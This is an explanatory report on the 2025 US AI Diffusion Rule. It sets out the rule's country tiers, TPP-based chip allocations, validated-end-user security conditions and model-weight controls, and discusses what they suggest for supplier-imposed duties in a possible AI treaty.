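# The US AI Diffusion Rule: country tiers, compute caps and what they suggest for exporter-set duties in an AI treaty

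## Background: how the United States came to set terms for AI chips, 2022 to 2024

The AI Diffusion Rule is the usual name for the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a regulation that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS is the agency of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces most export controls on civilian technology. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, sorted countries into three groups and capped the computing power that most of them could buy. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced under the Trump administration that it would rescind the rule, and told its officials not to enforce it.

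So no buyer ever had to stay within the caps, but the rule still matters because it went further than any earlier attempt by a chip-supplying state to set conditions for AI computing elsewhere. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn, called the rule unprecedented. Some proposals for an international AI treaty depend on chip exporters doing something similar, and the rule's history is the best available evidence of how that might go. That history starts in 2022, with export controls on China.

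### Why the controls fall on chips

An AI model is a program that consists of a long series of mathematical operations. Its developers first write the program's structure, which produces nothing useful until it is trained. To train it, they feed in large quantities of data while an algorithm scores the output and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each operation counts. Training the most advanced models takes more arithmetic than any single chip could finish in a useful time, so developers link thousands of specialised chips into a cluster inside a data centre. Running the finished model also takes chips. The program repeats its operations for every request, so a service with many users needs many chips.

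BIS wrote in the preamble to the 2025 rule that leading developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and planned far larger clusters by 2030. Chips are also easier to regulate than model weights, because building a cluster means buying, shipping and installing a large number of them, whereas a thief who copies weights can immediately send them anywhere in the world.

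### Licences, and how US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States. *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a re-export to include a shipment from one foreign country to another, if the item is "subject to the EAR". That phrase means only that BIS has jurisdiction over the item. Whether the seller needs permission depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it.

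An export licence is official permission to ship a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* (2023) defines a licence exception as a standing authorisation to ship, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a licence. When a seller has to apply for a licence, the regulations usually set a presumption for officials to follow. Officials grant the licence under a presumption of approval unless they have a reason to refuse, and refuse it under a presumption of denial unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. For a company planning a data centre, a presumption of denial comes close to a ban. If neither presumption applies, officials decide case by case.

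US export rules cover some goods made abroad. This matters because Nvidia, the American company that designs the most widely used AI chips, has them made largely in Taiwan, and a chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a data centre in Malaysia may never enter the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists the goods covered: everything inside the United States, goods of US origin wherever they are, foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content, and certain "direct products" of American technology. The foreign direct product rule defines this last category.

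BIS wrote a version of it specifically for advanced computing in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), its first set of AI chip controls. Reduced to its main steps, the test for a chip made abroad runs as follows:

1. Is the chip the direct product of specified technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR? If not, does it come from a plant, or from a major component of a plant, that is a direct product of specified US technology or software? A factory that relies on such a machine can meet this test.
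2. Does the chip reach the performance thresholds in the control list?
3. Does the seller know that the chip is going to a covered destination, or into a computer that is going there?

If the answer at each step is yes, the foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR, and the seller needs a licence just as it would to export the chip from the United States. In 2022 the only covered destination was China. The 2025 rule changed one part of the test, replacing the list of destinations in step three with the word "worldwide".

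Most advanced chips pass the first step wherever they are made because, as Gibson Dunn pointed out, nearly all of them still depend on some American software, technology or equipment. The law firm also doubted that BIS could enforce all that it claimed, since its use of foreign direct product rules had arguably far outpaced its ability to police them outside the United States. BIS can probably enforce the rules best against the few large firms that design and make these chips, because they need American tools and customers, and less well against a reseller several sales later.

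### Total processing performance

To cap computing power a regulator needs a unit for it. BIS adopted the present one, total processing performance (TPP), in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after companies complained that they could calculate the earlier measure in several ways. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

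summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for one particular step: multiplying two numbers and adding a third. By industry convention that step counts as two operations, hence the 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the larger of the two numbers multiplied. Where a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Some chips can also skip over zeros in the data, which lets manufacturers advertise a higher speed. The regulation disregards this and takes the figure for "dense" data, where the chip performs every operation.

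Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. That figure already counts each multiply-and-add as two, so

989 × 16 = 15,824,

or about 15,800 TPP. The main control threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second or at 600 trillion 8-bit ones. An H100 is more than three times over the line.

For an order of many chips, an applicant adds up the TPP of each one, according to the licensing instructions reproduced on the reference site CustomsMobile. Dividing any TPP figure by 15,800 therefore gives the equivalent number of H100s. The White House used much the same method. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports the White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP, one of the allowances in the 2025 rule, equaled roughly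 1,700 advanced chips, close to the 1,703 that dividing by 15,800 gives.

The H100 also helps show what counts as a large cluster. The 2025 rule set its threshold for controlled AI models at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. One H100 running at its theoretical peak would take about 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand H100s, with a combined 158 million TPP, would take about four months at peak and longer in practice, since no cluster runs at its peak throughout. TPP measures only this theoretical peak, which is a weakness of the unit. It ignores how fast a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips, so two clusters with the same TPP can differ considerably in what they can train. However, a customs officer can calculate TPP from a data sheet.

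### The controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024

BIS released the first controls on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to send advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. They also covered equipment for making such chips. Gibson Dunn describes this as a "chokepoint" strategy, in which BIS controlled the parts of the semiconductor industry where the United States and its allies held a large technical lead. BIS justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve calculations for designing and testing weapons, including nuclear weapons, and monitor its own citizens. BIS also extended its reach over foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations, including several national supercomputing centres. More conventional controls would have missed the many supercomputer parts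 made in factories outside the United States.

A year later BIS had found two gaps in the 2022 controls, one of them technical. Chips just under the thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones, and a buyer could combine many small chips to match a few big ones. BIS therefore added a measure of performance density, a chip's TPP divided by the area of its advanced circuitry, to be used alongside TPP so that the controls also covered chips that were small but powerful for their size.

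The other gap was geographical, and it matters more for what followed. Press reports had identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and others that operated data centres outside China. In October 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement to many more countries, drawn from its existing lists for national security, missile technology and US arms embargoes, but left out close partners that also appeared on those lists. Sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam now needed licences. BIS also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. This covered a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany, for example, although Germany itself was not subject to the licence requirement.

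Sales to the newly added countries outside the arms embargo had a presumption of approval, unless the customer had a parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. Sales to the embargoed countries, or to their companies abroad, faced a presumption of denial. On the face of the text, the change meant paperwork and delay for the Gulf states more than refusal. It also required Washington to decide on each large shipment, which meant it could ask for something in return. BIS left largely open the option of remote access, in which a customer rents computing power over a network without taking delivery of a chip, but it asked cloud companies for comments on possible rules.

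In October 2024 BIS offered the countries under licence a quicker route. It adapted an existing programme, the validated end user (VEU) authorisation, so that a data-centre company could win approval once and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Companies in arms-embargoed countries could not apply. The others had to supply a good deal of information. As the notice in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, set out, an applicant had to:

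- list its current and potential customers, unless the law or some other exceptional circumstance prevented it;
- describe its physical security and cybersecurity, and its plans for vetting staff;
- agree to on-site reviews by US officials;
- report to BIS twice a year once it had approval.

BIS could add conditions, such as a bar on selling computing power above a set level to countries of concern. Officials would also consider whether the host country had given the United States assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. An interested company's government would have to approach the Commerce and State Departments to give those assurances.

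### From small numbers of chips to large clusters

BIS based the 2022 and 2023 controls on its conclusion that Chinese military and intelligence services could benefit from even a small quantity of advanced chips. The controls therefore depended on the destination and the customer, and the size of an order hardly mattered. BIS treated other countries as places through which chips might reach China.

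The 2025 rule had a different premise. BIS wrote that it had already dealt with small quantities of chips going to adversaries, had then studied large quantities going to everyone else, and had decided to restrict exports big enough to train the most advanced models. It called this "a logical extension" of the earlier controls, and in one respect it was, since a large cluster in a third country is an attractive target for theft or diversion. BIS saw some risk of that even in an allied country with good export controls. But it also argued in the preamble that a staged release would leave time to understand the dangers of each generation of models before the largest clusters spread, and that US security required the United States to keep its lead in AI. These two reasons apply even to a cluster in Poland or India whose chips never reach China.

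The United States had long ranked countries for computer exports. Its rules for high-performance computers used "Computer Tiers", and in 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) moved Bulgaria from Tier 3 to Tier 1. In January 2025, the United States added a cap on the total computing power that companies in friendly countries could import, and set conditions for exceeding it.

### Treaty duties and supplier-imposed duties

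The data-centre programme of 2024 relied on supplier-imposed duties, which are obligations a recipient accepts because the supplier makes them a condition of sale. An operator in the United Arab Emirates, for example, would admit American inspectors because it wanted the chips. Such a duty depends on the buyer's need for the goods rather than on a state's consent to a treaty. Whether these terms can also bind other states in law is a separate question.

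A party to a treaty can expect the other parties to keep to its terms until they amend it or withdraw, but BIS could rewrite or drop the conditions of a VEU authorisation without any recipient's agreement. The buyers' commitment is no firmer, because they need American chips only as long as the alternatives are worse. BIS reported that many companies commenting on the 2022 controls worried that the burden on re-exporters would lead manufacturers to design American content out of their products. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would take the place of American firms. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put US companies at a disadvantage, and that it meant to keep its own as narrow as it could.

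Some arrangements are partly agreed and partly imposed. A host government that gives Washington assurances so that a local company can get chips has consented to them, but it may have had little power to negotiate the terms. In the 2022 rule, BIS described its chip control as unilateral and undertook to replace it if a multilateral export control regime, a group of states that coordinate their controls, adopted one of its own. The regime's members would then have agreed to the control, but a country outside the regime that only buys chips would still have had the duty imposed by its suppliers.

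## January 2025: three groups of countries and their chip allowances

The AI Diffusion Rule exempted most orders from its worldwide licence requirement. How many chips a buyer could get depended on which of the three country groups the chips were going to, which group the buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered in, and whether the buyer had agreed to American security conditions.

### The country lists

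The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed 18 partners in the top tier with the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS left its strict controls on them unchanged. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a guide to the rule by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists Cambodia, Iraq, Lebanon and Haiti in this group, along with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Every other country fell into the middle tier. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen.

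BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. The government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign-policy interests that the United States shares with its allies. When BIS restated the criteria for the same countries later in the document, in explaining its controls on AI models, it said instead that the ecosystem had to encourage uses with significant economic benefits. An outsider can at least examine a country's export controls, but it is much harder to see how a government could have shown that it had the right ecosystem under either wording.

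The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published no scores or country assessments, and it set out no procedure for governments to apply to join the top tier. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in that tier. Austria, Greece, Poland, Portugal and the three Baltic states were among those left out. The top tier also differed from an older list in BIS's codified regulations of countries that get favourable treatment for encryption products. That list includes all 27 EU members but neither South Korea nor Taiwan, which were both in the top tier.

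CSIS suspected that Washington applied an unofficial "secondary filter", choosing partners whose re-export controls and enforcement closely matched its own. That would fit the criterion about diversion, but CSIS inferred it from the names on the list, and nothing in the rule confirms it. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands may also have been favoured because they are central to the semiconductor industry, so the United States needed their cooperation more than Portugal's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which wanted to keep some form of country tiers, argued for better treatment of India, Israel and Poland.

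A company in a top-tier country could buy chips without a licence, and in any quantity, if its ultimate parent also had its headquarters in the top tier. A Polish company's data centre in Germany did not qualify, because Poland was outside the top tier. The buyer first had to certify that it would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent them out for certain kinds of training. The seller had to file this certificate with BIS if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. Given these conditions, the statement in the White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that no restrictions applied to chip sales to the 18 top-tier partners was nearly, but not entirely, true.

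The rule's effect on middle-tier countries depended on the licensing rules they already faced. Polish and Swiss companies had needed no licence for these chips and now needed one for any large order. Companies in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam had needed a licence for data-centre chips since 2023 and could now buy a modest number each year without one. CSIS therefore expected some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia to benefit from the rule.

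### Small orders and individual licences

Chips could reach a middle-tier country by several routes, but only some counted against the country allocation, the total that BIS would license for export there from 2025 to 2027.

| Route | Limit | Approximate number of H100s | Counted against the country allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year | 1,700 | No |
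| Individual licence | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Individual licence after government assurances | Up to 1,580 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | Up to 100,000 | Yes |
| National validated end user (NVEU) | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000 rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user (UVEU) | 7% of the firm's computing power in any one country outside the top tier, 25% in all of them together | Depends on the firm | No |

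The small-order exception was the simplest route, and the White House expected it to cover the overwhelming majority of chip orders, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and send BIS a certificate that the buyer was still within its annual limit. Sellers also had to notify BIS of shipments of about 200 H100s or more. A company's subsidiaries shared one allowance because BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company.

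BIS did not limit how many buyers in one country could use this exception. Ten unrelated companies that each bought the maximum in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have acquired 807 million TPP, slightly more than a whole country's allocation, and none of it would have counted against that allocation. BIS justified the exception on the grounds that each purchase was well below what a developer would need to train the most advanced models. By that reasoning, 50,000 chips spread over many small owners were less of a concern than 50,000 held by one company.

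Some other chips could enter without affecting the allocation. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a study of US AI policy by the research firm Rhodium Group, pointed out that chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count. BIS also had an exception for chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, and extended it to every country outside the bottom tier. Another exception let private companies receive chips for development, manufacture or storage before shipping them on to customers outside the bottom tier. Under this exception, a packaging plant in Malaysia could handle any number of H100s if it kept count of them and did not use them to train AI models.

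A larger order from a company without approved status needed an individual licence. BIS would presume approval until its licences for that country reached 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s. CSIS put the cost of that many chips at roughly $1.25 billion. After that, BIS would apply a "policy of denial", which Perkins Coie took to mean that it would refuse applications. The allocation was the same for every country, so India, with 1.4 billion people, could license no more than Malta, with about half a million.

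BIS required a purchase order with each application and cut the usual life of a licence from four years to one. Both measures made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's allocation before it was ready to use the chips. The rule had no method for dividing the allocation among companies. BIS planned to publish running totals on its website, and the chips would presumably have gone to whoever got a licence first. The host government had no formal say in which companies received them.

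### A three-year total or an annual one?

BIS described the country allocation in two inconsistent ways. In one passage of the preamble, it called the 790 million TPP a "cumulative installed base" for the whole period to the end of 2027, and chips would stop counting toward it when they failed or their owner sold them. On the next page, it wrote that it would add up the TPP licensed to each country "in a given calendar year". If the count had started again each January, BIS could have licensed 790 million TPP to a country three times, or about 150,000 H100s in all.

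Under the regulation that follows the preamble, BIS was to total the licences for each country "cumulatively beginning in 2025", with no new allowance each year. An agency's regulation normally prevails over its preamble, so the figure was a three-year total. Rhodium Group and CSIS both read it that way.

"Installed base" was a poor name, because the phrase would normally cover every chip already running in a country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excluded everything exported before 2025. Even a country with large data centres therefore started from zero. The rule set the start of the count at its effective date, 13 January 2025, but BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a web page of figures and answers to common questions, gave 1 January.

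It is also unclear how BIS would have deducted retired chips. BIS required approved companies to report losses and resales twice a year, but set out no similar procedure for buyers with ordinary licences. CSIS wrote that a country that used up its allocation in 2025 or 2026 could import nothing more until after 2027. This reading was too strict, because retired chips would in principle have made room for new ones, and the routes outside the allocation would have stayed open.

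### Assurances and approved companies

A government could get a larger allocation by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would then add the country to a separate list and raise its allocation by up to 100%, to at most 1,580 million TPP. The White House described this as doubling the cap, although the regulation allowed BIS to grant a smaller increase. The list was empty when BIS published it, and it was still empty in the codified text that BIS displayed in September 2025.

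Companies that wanted more chips than this could seek approval as validated end users. BIS split this programme, created for data centres in October 2024, into national and universal versions. The national version, NVEU, was open to companies from any country outside the bottom tier, and each approval covered one country. Supplement No. 10 to the rule made approval depend on an arrangement between that country's government and the United States, although elsewhere BIS wrote only that it "may" seek assurances before approving a company. A Polish firm might therefore have had to wait for its own government to reach an agreement with Washington.

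Each approved company had its own limit in each country, and several could operate side by side. The limit covered all the controlled chips the company had there, and BIS set it in advance for each quarter:

| Period | Limit per company per country (million TPP) | Approximate number of H100s | Country allocation as a share of this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633.0 | 40,000 | 125% |
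| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 | 83% |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266.0 | 80,000 | 62% |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899.0 | 120,000 | 42% |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 29% |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 23% |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 18% |
| 2027, all year | 5,064.0 | 320,000 | 16% |

Every limit in the table is a multiple of 15,825 TPP, almost exactly the rating of one H100. BIS seems to have set the limits in round numbers of chips and then converted them to TPP.

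BIS based those numbers on the size of the clusters that developers would need to train the largest models, and on how fast it expected those clusters to grow over three years. It then set the limits about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the frontier. If the limit for early 2026 matched the frontier of early 2025, BIS believed when it issued the rule that training the most advanced models took about 120,000 H100s, and it expected that figure to reach 320,000 by early 2026.

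The 12-month gap depended on the accuracy of that forecast, because BIS fixed the numbers in advance so that companies could plan. If leading developers built clusters faster than BIS expected, approved companies elsewhere would fall more than a year behind. The gap would narrow if developers found ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, and the schedule had no mechanism for correcting this. The limit also covered all of a company's controlled chips in the country, including those used to answer users' requests, so a company would have had to put nearly all of them into a single training cluster to stay within a year of the frontier.

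The universal form, UVEU, was for companies headquartered in the top tier. A single approval let them build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier, as long as they told BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new site. BIS committed to deciding complete applications within 30 days where appropriate, but made no such commitment for the national form.

BIS limited where a UVEU could keep its chips, but set no fixed number. At most 25% of the company's computing power could be outside the top tier, and at most 7% in any one country there, so a company had to use at least four of those countries to reach the full 25%. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The calculation included everything that the company's parents and subsidiaries owned, so the permitted number of chips abroad grew with the group.

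These percentages were close to the industry's existing distribution of data centres. CSIS, using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that more than half of AI data-centre capacity was in the United States and more than three quarters in the top tier as a whole. A cloud company with a typical spread of sites would have had some room to expand, but one that concentrated its growth in a single country might not. CSIS expected the American cloud company Oracle to exceed the 7% limit with its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia.

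Chips that went to approved companies of either kind did not count against the country's allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained this on its web page with a hypothetical company, ABC. While ABC lacked approved status, its licences would count against the host country's allocation. Once it became an NVEU, it would have its own allowance, and its purchases would no longer reduce what other companies in that country could license.

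### An example: Poland

Poland, a member of both the EU and NATO, was in the middle tier. A Polish university that wanted 1,500 H100s for research could buy them under the small-order exception, which would allow it about 1,700 a year, or 5,100 over three years.

A Polish cloud company without approved status then orders 20,000 H100s. The order totals 316 million TPP, so the company needs a licence, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of approval. Poland has 474 million TPP left, enough for 30,000 more H100s. If another company gets a licence for all of those, BIS refuses the next applicant. The Polish government can offer assurances, and if BIS accepts them, BIS may license up to 50,000 more.

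Next, the cloud company wins approval as an NVEU. It can have 100,000 H100s in Poland by the end of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027. The 20,000 it already owns count towards its company limit, which covers its whole stock. BIS did not explain whether those chips would also go back into Poland's allocation for others to use. A second approved Polish company would have its own limit of the same size.

An American cloud firm that owns the equivalent of one million H100s could have brought in more. With UVEU status its limits would be:

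- 70,000 in Poland, which is 7% of its total;
- 250,000 in all countries outside the top tier, including Poland;
- 500,000 outside the United States.

If the company used all 250,000 of the chips it was allowed outside the top tier, it could put another 250,000 in partners such as Germany and Japan. If its total grew to two million, its limit in Poland would rise to 140,000 without any decision by the Polish government or change to Poland's allocation.

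The position is less clear if the American firm has no UVEU status and applies for a licence to ship chips to Poland. Two of BIS's provisions would cover this application. One was a presumption of approval for companies with top-tier headquarters, and the other was a policy of denial for shipments to any middle-tier country that had used up its allocation. Perkins Coie treated the allocation as a limit on "all other exports", after those to companies with top-tier headquarters, which suggests that the presumption of approval would apply. According to BIS, the firm's chips would still count against Poland's allocation. If both readings are right, an American firm could have used up Poland's allocation and kept buying after Polish companies had to stop. However, the White House described the 50,000 as a limit on every company without approved status. BIS never had to decide such a case.

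Poland could have hosted about 490,000 H100s in 2027, not counting small orders, with assurances in place, one approved Polish company and one American cloud firm of this size. Of these, 100,000 would have come under ordinary licences, 320,000 under the Polish company's approval and 70,000 under the American firm's. The basic allocation of 50,000, about a tenth of that total, restricted what companies could buy without joining an American approval programme, while those that joined could buy much more.

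### The fixed allocation and the rising company limit

BIS wrote that the country allocations would reduce the risk of diversion and encourage companies to meet the conditions for VEU status. The schedule would have strengthened this incentive over time. In early 2025, a country's whole allocation was about 25% larger than the limit there for one company with VEU status. By 2027, the company's limit would have grown eightfold while the allocation stayed the same, leaving the allocation at 16% of the limit. From the second quarter of 2026 until it reached its 2027 level, the company's limit was to rise each quarter by 791 million TPP, slightly more than a country's allocation for all three years.

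CSIS also noted that an allocation covering 50,000 H100s would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or about 13,200 of the GB300s after that, and concluded that the caps would become more restrictive as hardware improved. The total rated computing power would be the same in each case, however, so a country would be worse off only relative to places where computing power was growing, including any approved companies within its own borders.

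The allocation was also large relative to BIS's own threshold for controlled AI models, 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. A cluster of 50,000 H100s could perform that many in about 23 days at its theoretical peak, or in about two months at 40% of peak. A company that won its country's entire allocation would therefore have had enough chips to train a model above the threshold. BIS wrote that the allocation would allow countries to develop any model short of the frontier, so it must have expected the frontier to move well beyond 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also did not rely on chip numbers alone, since it restricted what approved companies could train outside the top tier.

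BIS set no allocations for the years after 2027, citing changes in national security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry. It planned to review the figures every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. A data centre can take several years to build and fill, but a middle-tier government deciding in 2025 whether to build a data-centre industry on ordinary licences would have had figures for only three years.

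## What recipients had to do: security conditions, assurances and controls on AI models

Besides limiting how many chips a buyer could own, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed duties on the exporter, the company that owned the chips, the cloud provider that rented them out and the government of the country that hosted them. Some companies had to sign a short certificate. Others would have had to run their data centres to security standards written for the US government.

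### Exporters and top-tier buyers

A German company with a German parent had light duties. Before the first shipment, the exporter had to tell it how US regulations classified the chips and obtain a signed certificate. In it, the buyer agreed to do none of the following without permission from BIS:

- pass the chips to a use or user that US export rules prohibit;
- pass them to a company located or headquartered outside the top tier, or with its ultimate parent there;
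- rent them to such a company to train an AI model above a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Each buyer signed the certificate once. After that, the exporter only had to state in writing with each shipment that it was relying on this exception. BIS did not require inspections or regular reports as part of the certificate, and it would not have received a copy from buyers below the filing threshold.

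BIS worded the promise about renting out computing capacity in two ways. The preamble barred the buyer from providing access "sufficient to train" a model above the threshold, while the certificate that buyers would have signed barred access "for training" one. The certificate's wording was harder to police, because a cloud company can measure how much capacity a customer rents but has to find out what the customer uses it for.

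### Applying for approved status

A company that wanted VEU status had to own the chips. If a different company operated them, the operator needed its own approval. If the owner could not vouch for something, such as how a leased building was guarded, it had to name the company responsible and supply that company's written assurance.

Applicants for the national form, NVEU, had to answer more questions than applicants for the universal form. They had to list their customers, as all applicants had under the 2024 programme, and explain how they would verify that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested using "ping times", the time a signal takes to travel to a nearby secure server and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometres from the server. A slow response is much weaker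 evidence of location, since a busy network can also cause it.

BIS and other US agencies would then review the application. For the universal form, BIS promised to add no requirements beyond its published list when it granted the original application, but NVEU applicants might face further conditions depending on the risks BIS saw in their location. A company that was refused could still apply for ordinary licences.

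### The conditions for approved companies

The published list is the *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations. It has 19 paragraphs and was still in the codified regulations in August 2026, more than a year after BIS stopped enforcing the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to meet most of the paragraphs, and until 15 January 2026 to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, which cover data-centre security, AI cybersecurity and staff.

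The company itself needed a credible plan or a track record on security, compliance with US export law and respect for human rights (paragraph 1). The company, its parents and its subsidiaries could not have ties, including joint research, to the military and intelligence bodies that US export rules single out (paragraph 2). BIS would examine the company's ownership for influence from Macau or an embargoed country, using standards from the US programme for contractors that handle classified information (paragraph 13).

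Paragraph 3 went furthest into a company's other business and would have committed applicants to a good part of American economic policy towards China. A Polish applicant would have had to follow the US rules on outbound investment, which restrict American investment in certain Chinese technology firms, as if it were an American company. It would also have had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies headquartered in the bottom tier. It would have had to report any joint ventures with those companies and any stakes they held in its shares or debt, with a narrow exception for small stakes in companies listed mainly on top-tier exchanges.

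Other paragraphs covered the handling of chips from factory to disposal. The company had to agree a security plan for each delivery with its supplier, inspect the goods on arrival and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days (paragraph 16). It could not transfer chips to the bottom tier or to people and organisations on US blacklists (paragraph 4). A UVEU had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, and BIS could respond with a licence requirement or new conditions (paragraph 5). Paragraph 6 set the UVEU's geographical percentages. At the end of a chip's life, the owner had to wipe it and dispose of it in a way that others could verify (paragraph 17).

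BIS also restricted how companies could use the chips. Without its permission, no approved company could use 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model outside the top tier, or rent out chips for that purpose to a company headquartered outside it (paragraph 7). By 2027 a Polish NVEU could have owned 320,000 H100s, enough to perform that many operations in under four days at their theoretical peak, but it would have needed BIS's permission to train a model that large. Without permission, it could still have retrained an existing model of that size, using up to 25% of the original number of operations, and sold access to finished models.

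The weights of such models could be stored in a top-tier country. In a middle-tier country, they could be stored only at a secure site that a top-tier company owned or operated, and they could not be stored in the bottom tier at all (paragraph 8). A Polish company's own data centre in Poland would not have qualified, however secure it was. Paragraph 9 made the company responsible for ensuring that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses. BIS did not say how to establish this, and a cloud provider with thousands of customers would have struggled to do so.

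The security standards were much more specific. Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, along with nine further controls (paragraph 14). An outside assessor accredited by FedRAMP had to certify this every year. Core server areas could not have windows. The site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system, with a response time of 15 minutes. The company also needed procedures to prevent chips from being seized. BIS did not say by whom, but a host government is an obvious candidate, and a company could hardly promise to resist a lawful order from its own state.

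For cybersecurity, the company had to keep usage logs and store controlled model weights on machines that no other organisation used (paragraph 15). It also had to cap how fast data could leave through any interface connected to the weights. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second. Capping the rate is a practical defence because a thief stealing weights over a network has to move a very large file, while a user who asks a model questions receives little data in return.

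Under paragraph 18, the company had to vet everyone with access and run an insider-threat programme. BIS wanted it to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a bottom-tier country. Read literally, this would have included a former clerk in a Lebanese ministry. People who had worked for private companies from those countries needed extra vetting.

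Finally, the company had to account for its chips twice a year, keep records for five years, report its own breaches and admit BIS inspectors (paragraphs 10 and 11). The accounting duties were poorly drafted. One part of the rule set deadlines of 15 January and 15 July for inventories, while another set deadlines of 1 February and 1 August for a fuller count. Read literally, part of paragraph 10 also appears to require the company to report chips installed at sites in the top tier but not the middle tier, where BIS had most reason to count them. This was probably a mistake, since the next sentence requires the company to report its total computing power everywhere outside the bottom tier.

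### What governments had to promise

BIS wrote far less about the duties of governments. It described their assurances as a commitment to protect advanced chips "consistent with U.S. national security interests". It published no model text and did not explain whether a government would have to change its own export laws, admit American inspectors or limit its dealings with China. It also did not say how long the commitment would last or what would count as a breach.

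The rule described the procedure in almost as little detail. The State and Commerce Departments would lead any talks and could start them themselves. A company that wanted chips beyond its country's allocation was also supposed to say so in its licence application and give contact details for the right officials in the host government. In effect, companies would have lobbied their own governments to make promises to the United States, with no public standard for which promises would be enough.

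Either side could rescind an arrangement. BIS could then revoke the approval of NVEUs in that country and, if it thought this appropriate, end a UVEU's permission to operate there. A company that had met every condition might therefore lose its chip supply because of a dispute between its government and the US.

### The control on model weights

A cap on chips does not stop a developer from sending a finished model abroad. BIS therefore required a licence to export an unpublished model's weights to any country if the model was trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. It argued that someone who holds the weights can more easily remove the developer's safeguards, and that a single theft could put a model permanently in the hands of a terrorist group.

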